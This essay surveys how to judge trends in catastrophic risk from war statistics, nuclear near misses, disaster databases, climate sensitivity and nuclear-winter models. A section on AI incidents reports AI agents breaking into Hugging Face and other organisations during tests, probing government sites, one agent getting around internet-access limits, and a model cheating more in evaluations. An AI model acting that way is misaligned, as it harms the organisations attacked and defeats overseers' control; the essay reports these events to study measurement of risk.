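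The journalist Bob Woodward reported in *War* (2024) that US intelligence at one point in 2022 put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine at 50%. If that estimate was reasonable, the autumn of 2022 may well have been the most dangerous period since 1962. But the estimate depended on Russian forces facing a collapse in southern Ukraine, so it doesn't apply to 2026. The comparison with the past is also uneven, because historians can now read many once-secret documents from 1983, while the equivalent documents about the present remain secret.

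### Has large-scale war declined?

There are far more data on conventional war, and a nuclear war could well begin as one. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that nearly every kind of violence has declined. National Geographic quotes him as finding the decline at many scales, from the family to "major nations and states". His main evidence on war was the "long peace", the historian John Lewis Gaddis's name for the period since 1945, which has had no world war.

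Pinker's statistical critics accept that fewer people have died in battle since 1945. They disagree about whether the risk fell or the world was lucky. The mathematician and meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson had argued in the mid-twentieth century that wars start at random at a constant average rate, and that their sizes follow a power law:

Pr(a war kills more than x people) ∝ x^−(α−1)

Recent estimates put α, the power-law exponent for war sizes, at about 1.53. At that value, multiplying a given size by ten reduces the chance that a war exceeds it only to about 30% of what it was. So a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, and long periods without one are normal.

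Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, assembled 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. The distribution of casualties had such a heavy tail that the average would be infinite if nothing limited the size of a war. Since a war cannot kill more people than are alive, they fitted the tail on a stretched scale, where the world's population corresponds to infinity, and converted the results back. For conflicts with more than 145,000 casualties, adjusted to today's population, the average in the record was about 18 million. The corrected average was higher, at 37 million, because the record is too short to include the largest wars that could happen.

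They also found that conflicts with at least 5 million casualties began 93 years apart on average. At that rate, there is a 52% chance of going 60 years without one, so a lull of that length is very weak evidence that the risk has fallen.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested the long peace in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and described the test again in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). He used 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, taken from Correlates of War, a standard dataset. He defined a large war as one in the top quarter by battle deaths, meaning at least 26,625. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

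Clauset then simulated histories in which nothing had changed. He kept the starting dates of the wars but drew the size of each at random from the full list. In 62% of the simulated histories, at least one period, anywhere in the 181 years, was as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. If large wars arrive at a constant rate, the chance of five or fewer large wars in 1940–2003 specifically is about 15%, which is still too high to rule out luck.

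When he extended the simulations into the future, the postwar pattern had to continue for about 100 years after 2003 before luck became an implausible explanation for it by the usual 5% standard. With no large wars after 2003, it would have taken a few decades less, but the war in Ukraine has almost certainly passed his threshold for a large war. In the same model, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43% per century.

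The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). He had told Popular Science that it would take another 70 to 75 years without a war on the scale of the world wars before we could be confident that the rate of such wars had changed. He looked separately at how often conflicts start and how deadly they become. According to the bookseller jpc's description of the book, the rate at which conflicts start rose for nearly two centuries and dropped after the Cold War. But his research group concludes in *Trends in International Warfare* that extremely lethal wars are no less likely today than in the 1930s. He told Ohio State University's Mershon Center that the process of escalation that led to the world wars is still there.

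However, failing to detect a decline doesn't show that there was none. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel calculated in *After the Hemoclysm* that their own test had less than a 50% chance of detecting a 30% fall in the frequency of wars above the median size.

They also argue that Clauset and Braumoeller used the wrong data. For the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, Correlates of War counts a war between states only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore has no such wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes that period look too peaceful and the later one less of an improvement. Spagat and colleagues used Project Mars instead, which lists 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, including many that Correlates of War leaves out. Their counts give these rates:

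| Soldiers killed in battle | Wars per year, 1800–1950 | Wars per year, 1951–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 500 | 1.34 | 0.80 |
| More than 4,178 (the median) | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| More than 100,000 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

At the 1800–1950 rate, about 82 wars would have started between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few would be below 1 in 10,000. For wars above the median size, the equivalent chance is about 3%. The very largest wars started at almost exactly the same rate in both periods, with ten in the first 151 years and four in the next 61. But fourteen cases are too few to rule out that the true rate halved or doubled.

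Two other analyses estimated the date of the change from the data. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others in the 1830s and 1994. An analysis described in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) found that 1950 was the most likely date, but that 1939 and 1965 were also plausible.

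Part of the dispute is whether to divide deaths by world population. Pinker and Spagat's group do so because the result approximates one person's chance of dying in battle. Clauset objects that this assumes violence grows in proportion to population, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Population has grown so much that dividing by it almost always produces a decline. The adjusted figures are right for a threshold of a tenth of humanity, and the raw ones for a threshold of 10 million deaths. Adjusting for population extends the evidence for a decline after 1950 to much larger wars, but these are still far below either threshold.

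Recent data suggest the opposite. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since 1946. Conflicts between states doubled from four to eight. Rustad's institute, PRIO, reported 245,000 deaths, up from 188,000 in 2024, but the paper gives more than 255,000. *UCDP* (Gunnarsson, 2026) reported that deaths from one-sided violence, such as massacres of civilians, rose more than fivefold to about 76,500, while fighting between non-state groups killed fewer people than in any year since 2013.

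The increase from four to eight interstate conflicts is weak evidence that the underlying rate rose. If the rate were the same in both years and the conflicts were independent, chance would split the twelve conflicts at least this unevenly, with more in the later year, 19% of the time. Conventional wars of ordinary size probably became less frequent after 1950, but the record is too short to show whether wars large enough to count as global catastrophes did too.

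### Nuclear near misses

Near misses might provide more data if catastrophes are too rare to count. The best-known list is in *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), written for Chatham House, a research institute in London. It has 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which someone came close to using nuclear weapons. Four are from October and November 1962. In one, the Soviet Union sent four submarines to the Atlantic with authority to launch a nuclear attack without further orders from central command (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016, *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*).

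The later cases include false alarms in American and Soviet warning systems in 1979, 1980 and 1983, and a NATO exercise in 1983 that some Soviet officials may have thought was preparation for a real attack. In 1995 Russia briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile. The last two cases are crises between India and Pakistan.

According to the Taipei Times (2014), Lewis and colleagues concluded that the risk was higher than people had thought and appeared to be rising. The list supports the first claim better than the second, because it has four cases in two months of 1962, nine in the following forty years, and none after 2002.

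Near misses are also hard to turn into a probability of war. Beard and colleagues describe how the method can work for asteroid impacts. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, a century of records will most likely contain no impact, but it may contain several close passes. Astronomers can use geometry to estimate the impact rate from those passes. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so roughly 1 in 3,600 asteroids that pass within that distance will hit the Earth (gravity raises this a little).

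Nobody knows the equivalent fraction for nuclear near misses. If each of the 13 cases had a chance q of ending in an attack, the chance that none would was (1 − q)¹³, which stays above 5% until q reaches 21%. The record is therefore consistent with a 10% chance each time, or a risk of about 3% a year between 1962 and 2002, but also with a chance of 1 in 10,000, or about 0.003% a year. Some analysts try to estimate the fraction with fault trees, which break the path to war into steps.

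A near miss can be evidence of fragile systems or of working safeguards. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. One could conclude that peace depended on who happened to be on duty, or that a safeguard worked, because the Soviet Union had put a person there to catch errors and he caught one. There were also further steps between his report and a launch.

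To decide between these readings, we need to know how many barriers remained and whether they were independent. If one barrier remained, with a 10% chance of failing, the chance of disaster was 10%, but with three such independent barriers it was 0.1%. In a crisis the barriers are unlikely to be independent, because the tension that makes an officer believe a false alarm also makes a president believe it. Lewis and colleagues found that individuals had often prevented a launch by disobeying protocol. Those cases are stronger evidence of fragility, because nobody can rely on a safeguard that works only when someone breaks the rules.

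Near misses can also make later years safer. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 because they had trouble communicating during the Cuban missile crisis.

The number of near misses depends on the definition. Bennett lists twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously considered using them or might have considered it, and separately lists thirteen close calls with an accidental or unauthorised detonation. The Chatham House list also has thirteen entries but uses a different criterion. Bennett's second list covers a bomb that almost explodes when an aircraft crashes, even if there was no prospect of war.

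Secrecy distorts both the number of recorded near misses and their trend. Conn (2016), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, warns that her timeline is probably very incomplete because it relies on declassified American records. Disclosure can take decades. The public learned only in 2002 that an officer on a Soviet submarine had reportedly argued against firing a nuclear torpedo in 1962.

Suppose that near misses happen at a constant rate and take twenty years on average to become public, with the same chance of disclosure every year. We would know about 89% of those from forty to fifty years ago but only 21% of those from the last ten years, so the constant rate would look like a fourfold decline. The lack of known recent cases is therefore poor evidence that the danger has fallen.

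### Only survivors keep records

Some events are missing from every record because nobody would be left to write them down. Imagine 1,000 planets like ours, each with a 1% chance every year of a war that kills everyone. After 81 years, about 440 still have inhabitants, and none of those has had such a war. If the chance were 0.01% a year, about 990 would still have inhabitants, and their histories would also contain no such war. Because of this effect, which Beard and colleagues call an "anthropic shadow", the past would look safe to anyone able to study it even if the risk of extinction had been high.

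Some people think survival does tell us something about risk. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and they all miss. He could only be alive to wonder about it if they missed, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same logic, survivors should think that they are more likely to be on one of the safer planets. In the example above, 69% of surviving planets are in the safer group.

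This dispute has little effect on the 3.7% limit, because an attack on one city or most nuclear wars would leave billions of people to record what happened. Survivorship matters for the most extreme wars, which ordinary history also describes least well.

### Counting weather disasters

Weather disasters happen often enough to show a trend, but the trend in recorded disasters can differ from the trend in the weather. Most global figures come from EM-DAT, a database run by researchers at the University of Louvain in Belgium. It includes an event if at least ten people die, at least 100 people are affected, or a government declares an emergency or asks for international help.

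The World Meteorological Organization used this database for its *Atlas of Mortality and Economic Losses from Weather, Climate and Water Extremes* (2021). It counted 711 disasters in the 1970s, 3,536 in the 2000s and 3,165 in the 2010s. Climate change cannot have caused all of the fivefold rise to the 2000s. The database began in 1988, so researchers had to reconstruct earlier decades from the records they could find, and communications have improved greatly since then. Recorded earthquake disasters also rose, although a warmer atmosphere doesn't cause earthquakes.

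More events also meet the threshold as populations grow. A flood that affects 60 people is left out, but the same flood would count as a disaster if twice as many people lived in the valley. For similar reasons, the small fall in the 2010s doesn't show that the weather became less dangerous.

Deaths moved in the opposite direction, falling from more than 50,000 a year in the 1970s to fewer than 20,000 in the 2010s. Better warnings, shelters and evacuations explain much of this fall. In 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh, while Cyclone Sidr killed about 3,400 there in 2007. Such protection can outweigh a growing hazard. If the hazard rises by 20% and the number of people exposed doubles, but the share of them who die falls by 90%, deaths still fall by 76%.

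Disaster deaths, like war deaths, have a heavy tail. The 1970 cyclone caused more than half of the decade's disaster deaths, so a comparison that starts in 1970 depends heavily on one storm. Protection built for past extremes may also fail suddenly in a stronger event.

Some kinds of harm barely appear in the database. Harrington and Otto, in *Reconciling theory with the reality of African heatwaves* (2020), found only two heatwaves recorded for sub-Saharan Africa since 1900, with 71 deaths in total. Heat there is often extreme, but few places record the deaths it causes.

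Attribution studies avoid many of these problems because they measure the change in the weather itself. Scientists first define an event, such as a three-day average temperature above some value in a region. They then use observations and climate models to estimate how likely the event is in today's climate (p₁) and how likely it would be without human-caused warming (p₀). The ratio p₁/p₀ is how many times more likely that warming has made the event. Changes in reporting, population or shelters don't affect this ratio, but errors in the models do.

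According to the IPCC's 2021 assessment, a hot extreme that used to occur about once in ten years is about 2.8 times as likely with 1°C of warming, 4.1 times with 1.5°C and 5.6 times with 2°C. This is good evidence that the hazard from heat is rising even where deaths are falling. For droughts and storms, the increases are generally smaller or less certain.

Researchers can extend the method to deaths. *The burden of heat-related mortality attributable to recent human-induced climate change* (Vicedo-Cabrera and colleagues, 2021) estimated that warming caused 37% of heat deaths at 732 locations in 43 countries between 1991 and 2018.

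Scientists usually choose events for attribution studies because they were severe, so the share of studied events that warming made worse doesn't apply to all weather. The studies also cover only events that have already happened, none of which came close to killing 10 million people. They can show that floods and heatwaves are becoming more dangerous, but not how likely a global food crisis or a collapse of governments is.

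### What AI incident counts measure

The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm or near-harm from AI systems, and its editors group reports about the same event into one incident. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The incidents range from embarrassing chatbot answers to deaths, so the total is a poor guide to the chance of a catastrophe. The total also depends on which incidents journalists choose to report.

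The number of reported AI incidents equals the amount of AI use, times the number of incidents per use, times the share of incidents that someone detects and reports. If use doubled in 2024 and that share stayed the same, a 56% rise in reports would mean that incidents per use fell by 22%.

In 2026 AI companies disclosed a more worrying kind of incident, in which their own agents took unauthorised actions against real organisations. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' cyber abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, according to its technical report, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

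On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters. That month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI also disclosed that month that another agent had got around limits on its internet access during training.

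That makes about seven incidents if the probing of government sites counts as one. As with wars, the total depends on how one divides events, so the attack on Hugging Face could be one incident or 700.

The cluster of disclosures could mean that AI agents have become more dangerous. They can now break into real systems, and at least some did so when nobody had asked them to attack those targets. But companies were also running far more agents, sometimes more than a thousand in a single test, which would produce more incidents even if each agent behaved as before. And if the July attack led companies to search their logs more thoroughly, some of the later disclosures reflect better detection. The delay between the April tests and the July disclosure shows that incidents can stay hidden from the public for months.

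Repeating the same test on successive models partly avoids this problem, because the amount of use stays constant. METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than earlier public models in the same basic set-up is therefore better evidence of a change in behaviour than a count of incidents. However, a model may behave differently in a test than on a real task.

Companies also influence the count through what they choose to publish and how many agents they run. A company that pauses its agents after an incident will have fewer incidents for a while, whether or not it has fixed the cause. A company that ran twice as many agents and caught twice as large a share of their misbehaviour would report four times as many incidents, even if its agents were no more dangerous. Aviation authorities account for changes in use by comparing accidents with the number of flights. To do the same for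 AI, companies would have to publish how many hours their agents run, and outsiders would have to check a random sample of the logs.

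## Models of extreme warming, nuclear war and AI catastrophe

Researchers model a catastrophe by breaking the path to it into steps and estimating the probability of each one separately. An accidental nuclear war, for example, might need a false alarm, officers who take it seriously and a leader who orders a launch. Nobody has observed the whole sequence, but false alarms have happened many times, so there are data for at least one step. Researchers can also look for trends in individual steps rather than in the overall risk, such as whether false alarms have become more common or leaders more likely to believe them.

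### Types of model

The simplest models in the survey by Beard and colleagues are toy models, which may just multiply a few probabilities together. Hellman, for example, multiplied four probabilities to estimate the chance that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war. Toy models are easy to follow, but their results depend almost entirely on the numbers people put into them. Two groups of scientists used the same toy model to estimate the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

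Engineers developed fault trees to study how complicated systems fail. The modeller puts the disaster at the top and works backwards through everything that could cause it. Where several things must all go wrong, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities. Where any one of them is enough, an OR gate adds the probabilities, which is accurate as long as they are small. Suppose satellites and radar each send the president one false alarm every ten years, and the president has a 1% chance of responding to each with a launch. The risk is then (0.1 + 0.1) × 0.01, or 0.2% a year.

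That multiplication gives the wrong result if the modeller ignores any effect the steps have on one another. Bayesian networks avoid this problem by giving each step a separate probability for every state of the steps it depends on, such as one for calm periods and another for crises. Beard and colleagues consider these networks more rigorous than fault trees, but in 2020 they found that nobody had yet used one to study existential risk directly.

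Researchers can also adapt a large scientific model, such as a climate model. Beard and colleagues rate this method highest for rigour and for handling uncertainty, but it takes a lot of expertise. Most such models were not designed to study catastrophes, so experts may disagree about whether an extreme result is a warning or a failure of the model.

Without any of these, people rely on judgement. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of their sources relied on it at least in part, including every source on AI.

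Each step in a model adds uncertainty, but multiplying the limits of each step's range overstates the total. Suppose a model multiplies three independent estimates, each with a 90% range from a third of the best estimate to three times it. Multiplying the limits gives a range from 1/27 of the best estimate to 27 times it, but an error that large would require all three estimates to be badly wrong in the same direction. The 90% range for the product runs from about a seventh of the best estimate to about seven times it.

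### From emissions to damage

Ord divides the harm from climate change into three steps: how much carbon people emit, how much warming that carbon produces, and how much damage the warming does. He argues that news about the first two has lowered the existential risk. On emissions, the world is no longer on the highest of the standard pathways.

The second step depends on equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide. Without feedbacks it would be about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and clouds change too. If each degree of warming causes feedbacks that add another fraction f of a degree, and that extra warming causes feedbacks in turn, the total is

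1.2 × (1 + f + f² + …) = 1.2 / (1 − f)

The sensitivity is 2.4°C when f is 0.5, 3°C at 0.6, 4°C at 0.7 and 6°C at 0.8. Each equal increase in f therefore adds more warming than the last, which is one reason scientists found it hard to rule out very high sensitivities.

When the IPCC narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, it also put the chance that sensitivity is below 5°C at 95%. The table shows the results of fitting a lognormal distribution (a lopsided bell curve) to the old and new ranges.

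| Eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide | Chance under the old range | Chance under the new range |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2°C | 68% | 95% |
| More than 3°C | 40% | 57% |
| More than 4°C | 22% | 20% |
| More than 5°C | 12% | 5% |
| More than 6°C | 7% | 1% |

Under the new range, warming above roughly 4°C is less likely and milder warming is more likely. The estimated chance of more than 6°C falls by the largest proportion, but it also depends most on the shape of the fitted curve.

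How good this news is depends on emissions. On the highest pathway, RCP 8.5, carbon dioxide reaches about 936 parts per million in 2100. If it stayed there, the new range would make eventual warming of more than 6°C slightly more likely than the old one did, at 38% instead of 31%. At 538 parts per million, the 2100 level on the second-lowest pathway, the chance falls from about 6% to 0.6%. The narrower range lowers the risk of extreme warming only because emissions are no longer following the highest pathway. (These figures cover carbon dioxide alone, and the oceans would take centuries to finish warming.)

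Ord's argument doesn't include any good news about the third step, and the IPCC has become more pessimistic about it. In 2022 it judged that all five of its broad "reasons for concern", which include extreme weather and large-scale changes such as the loss of ice sheets, reach high or very high risk at lower temperatures than it had thought in 2014. This could cancel the benefit of the narrower range. Suppose scientists used to think that catastrophic damage began at 5°C and now think it begins at 4°C. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, the chance of reaching the threshold would rise from 12% under the old range to 20% under the new one.

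The IPCC's change is much stronger evidence about severe harm than about extinction, because its five categories do not measure extinction risk. So the reply doesn't refute Ord's narrow claim, but it undermines any broader claim that climate change has become less dangerous.

According to satellite data, the planet has been gaining heat faster since 2001. In 2025 Myhre and colleagues reported that climate models with low sensitivity fail to reproduce the size of that increase. Ruling out low sensitivity would matter a good deal for ordinary damage but little for the chance of extreme warming. In the fitted curve, ruling out every sensitivity below 2.5°C raises the chance of one above 5°C only from 5% to about 6%. James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2025 for a sensitivity of about 4.5°C, above the IPCC's likely range, and that result would matter more if it held up.

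### Is climate risk bounded?

People who call climate risk bounded usually mean that warming has an upper limit. The amount of fossil fuel sets one such limit. Modellers often use five trillion tonnes of carbon as a rough total, which would produce about 18 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide if burned. At the IPCC's central estimate of 0.45°C per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, that would warm the planet by about 8°C, though the ratio may not hold for emissions that large. Burning it all would take more than 400 years at the present rate of emissions.

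This physical ceiling is much too high to be reassuring. In practice, warming this century will be limited by when people stop adding carbon dioxide to the air, which depends on technology and policy. UNEP's projection of 2.8°C under current policies, for example, is a forecast of what people will do, not a physical limit.

Tipping points make it harder to put an upper limit on the harm from a given amount of warming. In 2022 Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the evidence on about 16 parts of the Earth system that could tip, such as the Greenland ice sheet. They concluded that warming of 1.5 to 2°C could trigger several of these tipping points and that many more would become likely at 2 to 3°C. In 2025 an international group of scientists led from the University of Exeter reported that warm-water coral reefs were already passing their tipping point.

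Nobody knows exactly where the thresholds are, so any further warming could cross one. If a system is equally likely to tip anywhere between 1.5 and 3°C, then warming from 1.5 to 2°C has a one-in-three chance of tipping it. With five such systems, all independent, the chance of tipping at least one is 87%. An ice sheet that had tipped could go on melting for centuries even if the temperature stopped rising. Most tipping points would add far more to the damage at a given temperature than to the temperature itself, and scientists do not expect them to cause runaway warming.

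The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that the tail could matter more than the rest of the distribution. If the chance of exceeding a given amount of warming falls to an eighth each time that amount doubles, but the damage grows sixteenfold, then each doubling adds twice as much to the expected damage as the one before, and the total has no limit. With a thinner tail, such as that of a bell curve, the probabilities fall fast enough to keep the total finite. Weitzman concluded that when the tail is fat enough, the value of preventing climate change depends mainly on how bad the worst outcomes are, and hardly at all on the most likely one.

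Damage can't be infinite, since a catastrophe can't destroy more than everything. William Nordhaus, another economist, objected that Weitzman's result holds only under strong assumptions about the shape of the tail and about how much people would pay to avoid a tiny chance of extinction. The narrower range for sensitivity also weakens the argument by making extreme warming less likely. But Weitzman's main point doesn't require infinite damage. If damage has a ceiling, the expected damage can still depend heavily on where that ceiling is.

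Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers had neglected the worst cases. They called for research on how warming could cause mass deaths indirectly, through war, disease or the failure of several food-producing regions at once. They estimated that if emissions and population both grew strongly, about 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million today. The affected countries would include two nuclear-armed states. Critics replied that climate research already relied too much on unrealistically high emissions. The two sides are partly discussing different things, because a society could break down at 3°C of warming, which doesn't require extreme emissions. *Climate Endgame* sets out a research agenda and doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are.

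Calling climate risk "bounded" is therefore little help in judging its size. The word also doesn't distinguish climate change from AI, because deaths and probabilities have a ceiling for every risk. Someone who says that AI risk is exponential while climate risk is bounded is usually comparing AI capability, which drives one risk, with the eventual outcome of the other. It would be fairer to compare AI capability with emissions, though we can't read the probability of a catastrophe from the growth of either.

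### A fault tree for accidental nuclear war

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a fault tree to estimate how often the United States or Russia would launch missiles because it wrongly believed it was under attack. The estimate excludes deliberate first strikes and unauthorised launches.

In the American system, a sign of attack from one type of sensor leads to a first conference, where operators check whether it is real. If a second type of sensor appears to confirm the attack, officers hold a more serious conference. If they then have high confidence in the warning, they brief the president, who may have anywhere from half an hour to almost no time to decide. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the Russian system works roughly the same way.

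Data existed for the early steps. From 1977 to 1983, the United States held between 43 and 255 conferences of the first kind each year. It held two of the second kind in each of three years and none in the other four. The later steps had no failures to count, because no leader has ever launched in response to a false alarm.

To estimate the probability of failure from a record with no failures, Barrett and colleagues first treated every possible value as equally likely, then updated using the record. After n occasions without a failure, this gives an average probability of 1/(n + 2). After thirty harmless alarms, for example, the estimated chance of failure at the next one would be about 3%, even if the true probability were zero.

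As a result, fewer false alarms do not lower the estimated risk in proportion. If false alarms had always been half as common, there would also be fewer past cases to show that officers rarely mistake one for a real attack. The model would therefore give a higher probability of a mistake for each alarm. This increase would reflect only weaker evidence, but in the estimate it would partly offset the real reduction in risk from having fewer alarms.

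For the remaining inputs, Barrett and colleagues used ranges instead of single values. They put the chance of a US–Russian crisis at between 0 and 6% a year, with 2% the most likely, and assumed that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. A computer then drew values at random from all the ranges 10,000 times. This produced the following estimates of the yearly chance of an accidental launch:

| | Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | Leaders would believe one only in a crisis |
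|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| 90% range | 0.02–7% | 0.001–5% |

In the main version of the model, the highest estimate of the annual chance of an accidental launch, 7%, is 350 times the lowest. Over ten years, the chance of a launch would be 0.2% at the lowest estimate and 52% at the highest. The historical record makes the highest values doubtful, because at 7% a year there would be only about a 3% chance of getting through fifty years without such a launch. At the median estimate of 0.9% a year, that chance would be 64%.

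Barrett and colleagues think some of their inputs are probably too high, but their model also leaves out many ways the system could fail. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and overall patterns than to specific outputs. One such pattern is that crises account for about half the average risk in the main version, even though the two countries would be in a crisis less than 0.2% of the time under the assumed ranges.

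The model is also useful for comparing policies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to discover that a warning was false, and the median estimate would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If only one country did, the estimate would fall to 0.5%. These comparisons may be more reliable than the estimates, because an error that affects every policy equally cancels out.

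Under the same approach, if crises became three times as likely and nothing else changed, the mean risk would double, from about 2% to 4% a year. But rerunning the model couldn't show whether the risk has risen since 2013 unless someone replaced the false-alarm counts from 1977–1983 with current ones. RAND researchers, who built simple fault trees for three routes to accidental war, found that the United States did not appear to have any consistently used method for assessing this risk.

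### From burning cities to famine

Other models estimate how many people a nuclear war would kill. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The modellers started with the amount of soot that burning cities would send into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. They used a climate model to estimate the cooling, then crop and fishery models to estimate how much food would remain.

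| Soot, million tonnes | Weapons used | Explosive power of each, kilotons | Killed directly, millions | Without food after two years, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 | 5,341 |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes one involving the United States, Russia and several other countries. In the smallest war, the main crops would yield 7% fewer calories on average over the next few years. In the largest, they would yield about 90% fewer after three or four years.

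The last column assumes that countries stop trading food and that people eat half the grain they now feed to animals. If everyone instead stopped feeding crops to animals, wasted no food at home and shared what was left equally around the world, there would be enough for everybody even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Such cooperation is unlikely after a nuclear war, but the result shows that the number of deaths depends on politics as well as climate.

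The amount of soot is disputed. According to *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), two groups of modellers reached opposite conclusions about whether a regional war would cause a nuclear winter because they disagreed about the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow. The group from two universities and the National Center for Atmospheric Research predicted a nuclear winter, while the group from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, did not.

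In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires that would follow if India and Pakistan each detonated fifty 15-kiloton weapons. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million in earlier work. But most of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain and snow could soon remove it. The effects on global temperature were small and lasted no more than five years.

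Reisner and colleagues also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed directly at an altitude of about 9 to 13 kilometres, and found cooling similar to that in earlier studies. The two groups therefore largely agree about what soot does once it is high enough, and disagree mainly about how high a burning city would send it.

Critics say that the Los Alamos simulations covered only 40 minutes of fire, in a suburb with less to burn than a dense city. The simulations also used dry air. Tarshish and Romps (2022) found that moisture makes a large difference, because water vapour releases heat as it condenses in a rising plume and can carry the smoke into the stratosphere. This finding is a strong objection to using dry simulations as evidence that the smoke would stay low, but it doesn't show how often a nuclear attack would start a firestorm, the huge merged fire that produces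 such a plume.

Ross pointed out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) that the disagreement is largely between scientists at universities and civilian laboratories, who tend to predict severe cooling, and those at nuclear weapons laboratories, who tend to doubt it. Ross, who sides with the civilian scientists, thinks the weapons laboratories have an institutional interest in the result, because severe cooling would make a first strike disastrous for the attacker too. Such an interest is a reason to check their assumptions carefully, but it isn't evidence about how high smoke rises.

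*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review by the US National Academies, requested by Congress. It did no modelling of its own, excluded radioactive fallout and did not predict the outcome of any particular war. The committee found that uncertainty accumulates from the first detonation through to the effects on society, and is greatest about the fires and their smoke and about how people and economies would respond. It recommended that several groups run their models on the same scenarios, as climate scientists already do, to show how the models differ. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

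The dispute over soot matters more if a catastrophe is defined as the death of a tenth of humanity than if it is defined as 10 million deaths. Even if no soot reached the stratosphere, the smallest war in the table would kill 27 million people directly. The largest would kill 360 million directly, which is less than a tenth of humanity, so whether a nuclear war could pass the higher threshold depends mainly on famine.

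### How severity changes with the arsenals

For large arsenals, famine grows more slowly than the number of weapons, as does direct damage to cities. A war with 4,400 weapons uses almost nine times as many as a war with 500, but leaves only twice as many people without food. This is partly because the larger war leaves most of the world's population without food, so fewer people remain to be affected. The National Academies also note that once smoke is thick enough, adding more may block little additional sunlight.

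The number of people without food also depends on the weapons' explosive power, which a count of warheads doesn't measure. With 250 weapons, increasing the power of each from 15 to 100 kilotons raises that number from 926 million to 2.08 billion.

Small arsenals may therefore deserve more attention than their share of the world total suggests. Adding a few hundred warheads to Russia's thousands would hardly change the worst possible war, but adding as many to India's and Pakistan's arsenals could make a war between them much deadlier. For now, though, the larger regional scenarios look too pessimistic. The two countries together had about 360 warheads in January 2026, fewer than the 500 in the fifth row. The National Academies consider a country more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. For India and Pakistan, that would mean about 180 weapons in total, between the first and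 second rows.

The largest scenario may also use too many weapons. The National Academies suggest 2,000 warheads as a plausible baseline for a major war, compared with the 4,400 in the table. Since harm levels off as the number of weapons rises, halving that number would probably reduce the famine by much less than half, but the scenarios don't include that case.

If nuclear arsenals start to grow again, the probability of war may be a greater concern than the number of deaths in a full-scale war, because existing arsenals could already do most of the harm.

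### Chains of premises about AI

AI has no equivalent of the soot models. The best-known attempt to divide the risk into steps is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He asked how likely AI systems were to take power from humanity permanently by 2070. Each step is a premise, and its probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
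|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform humans at important tasks | 65% |
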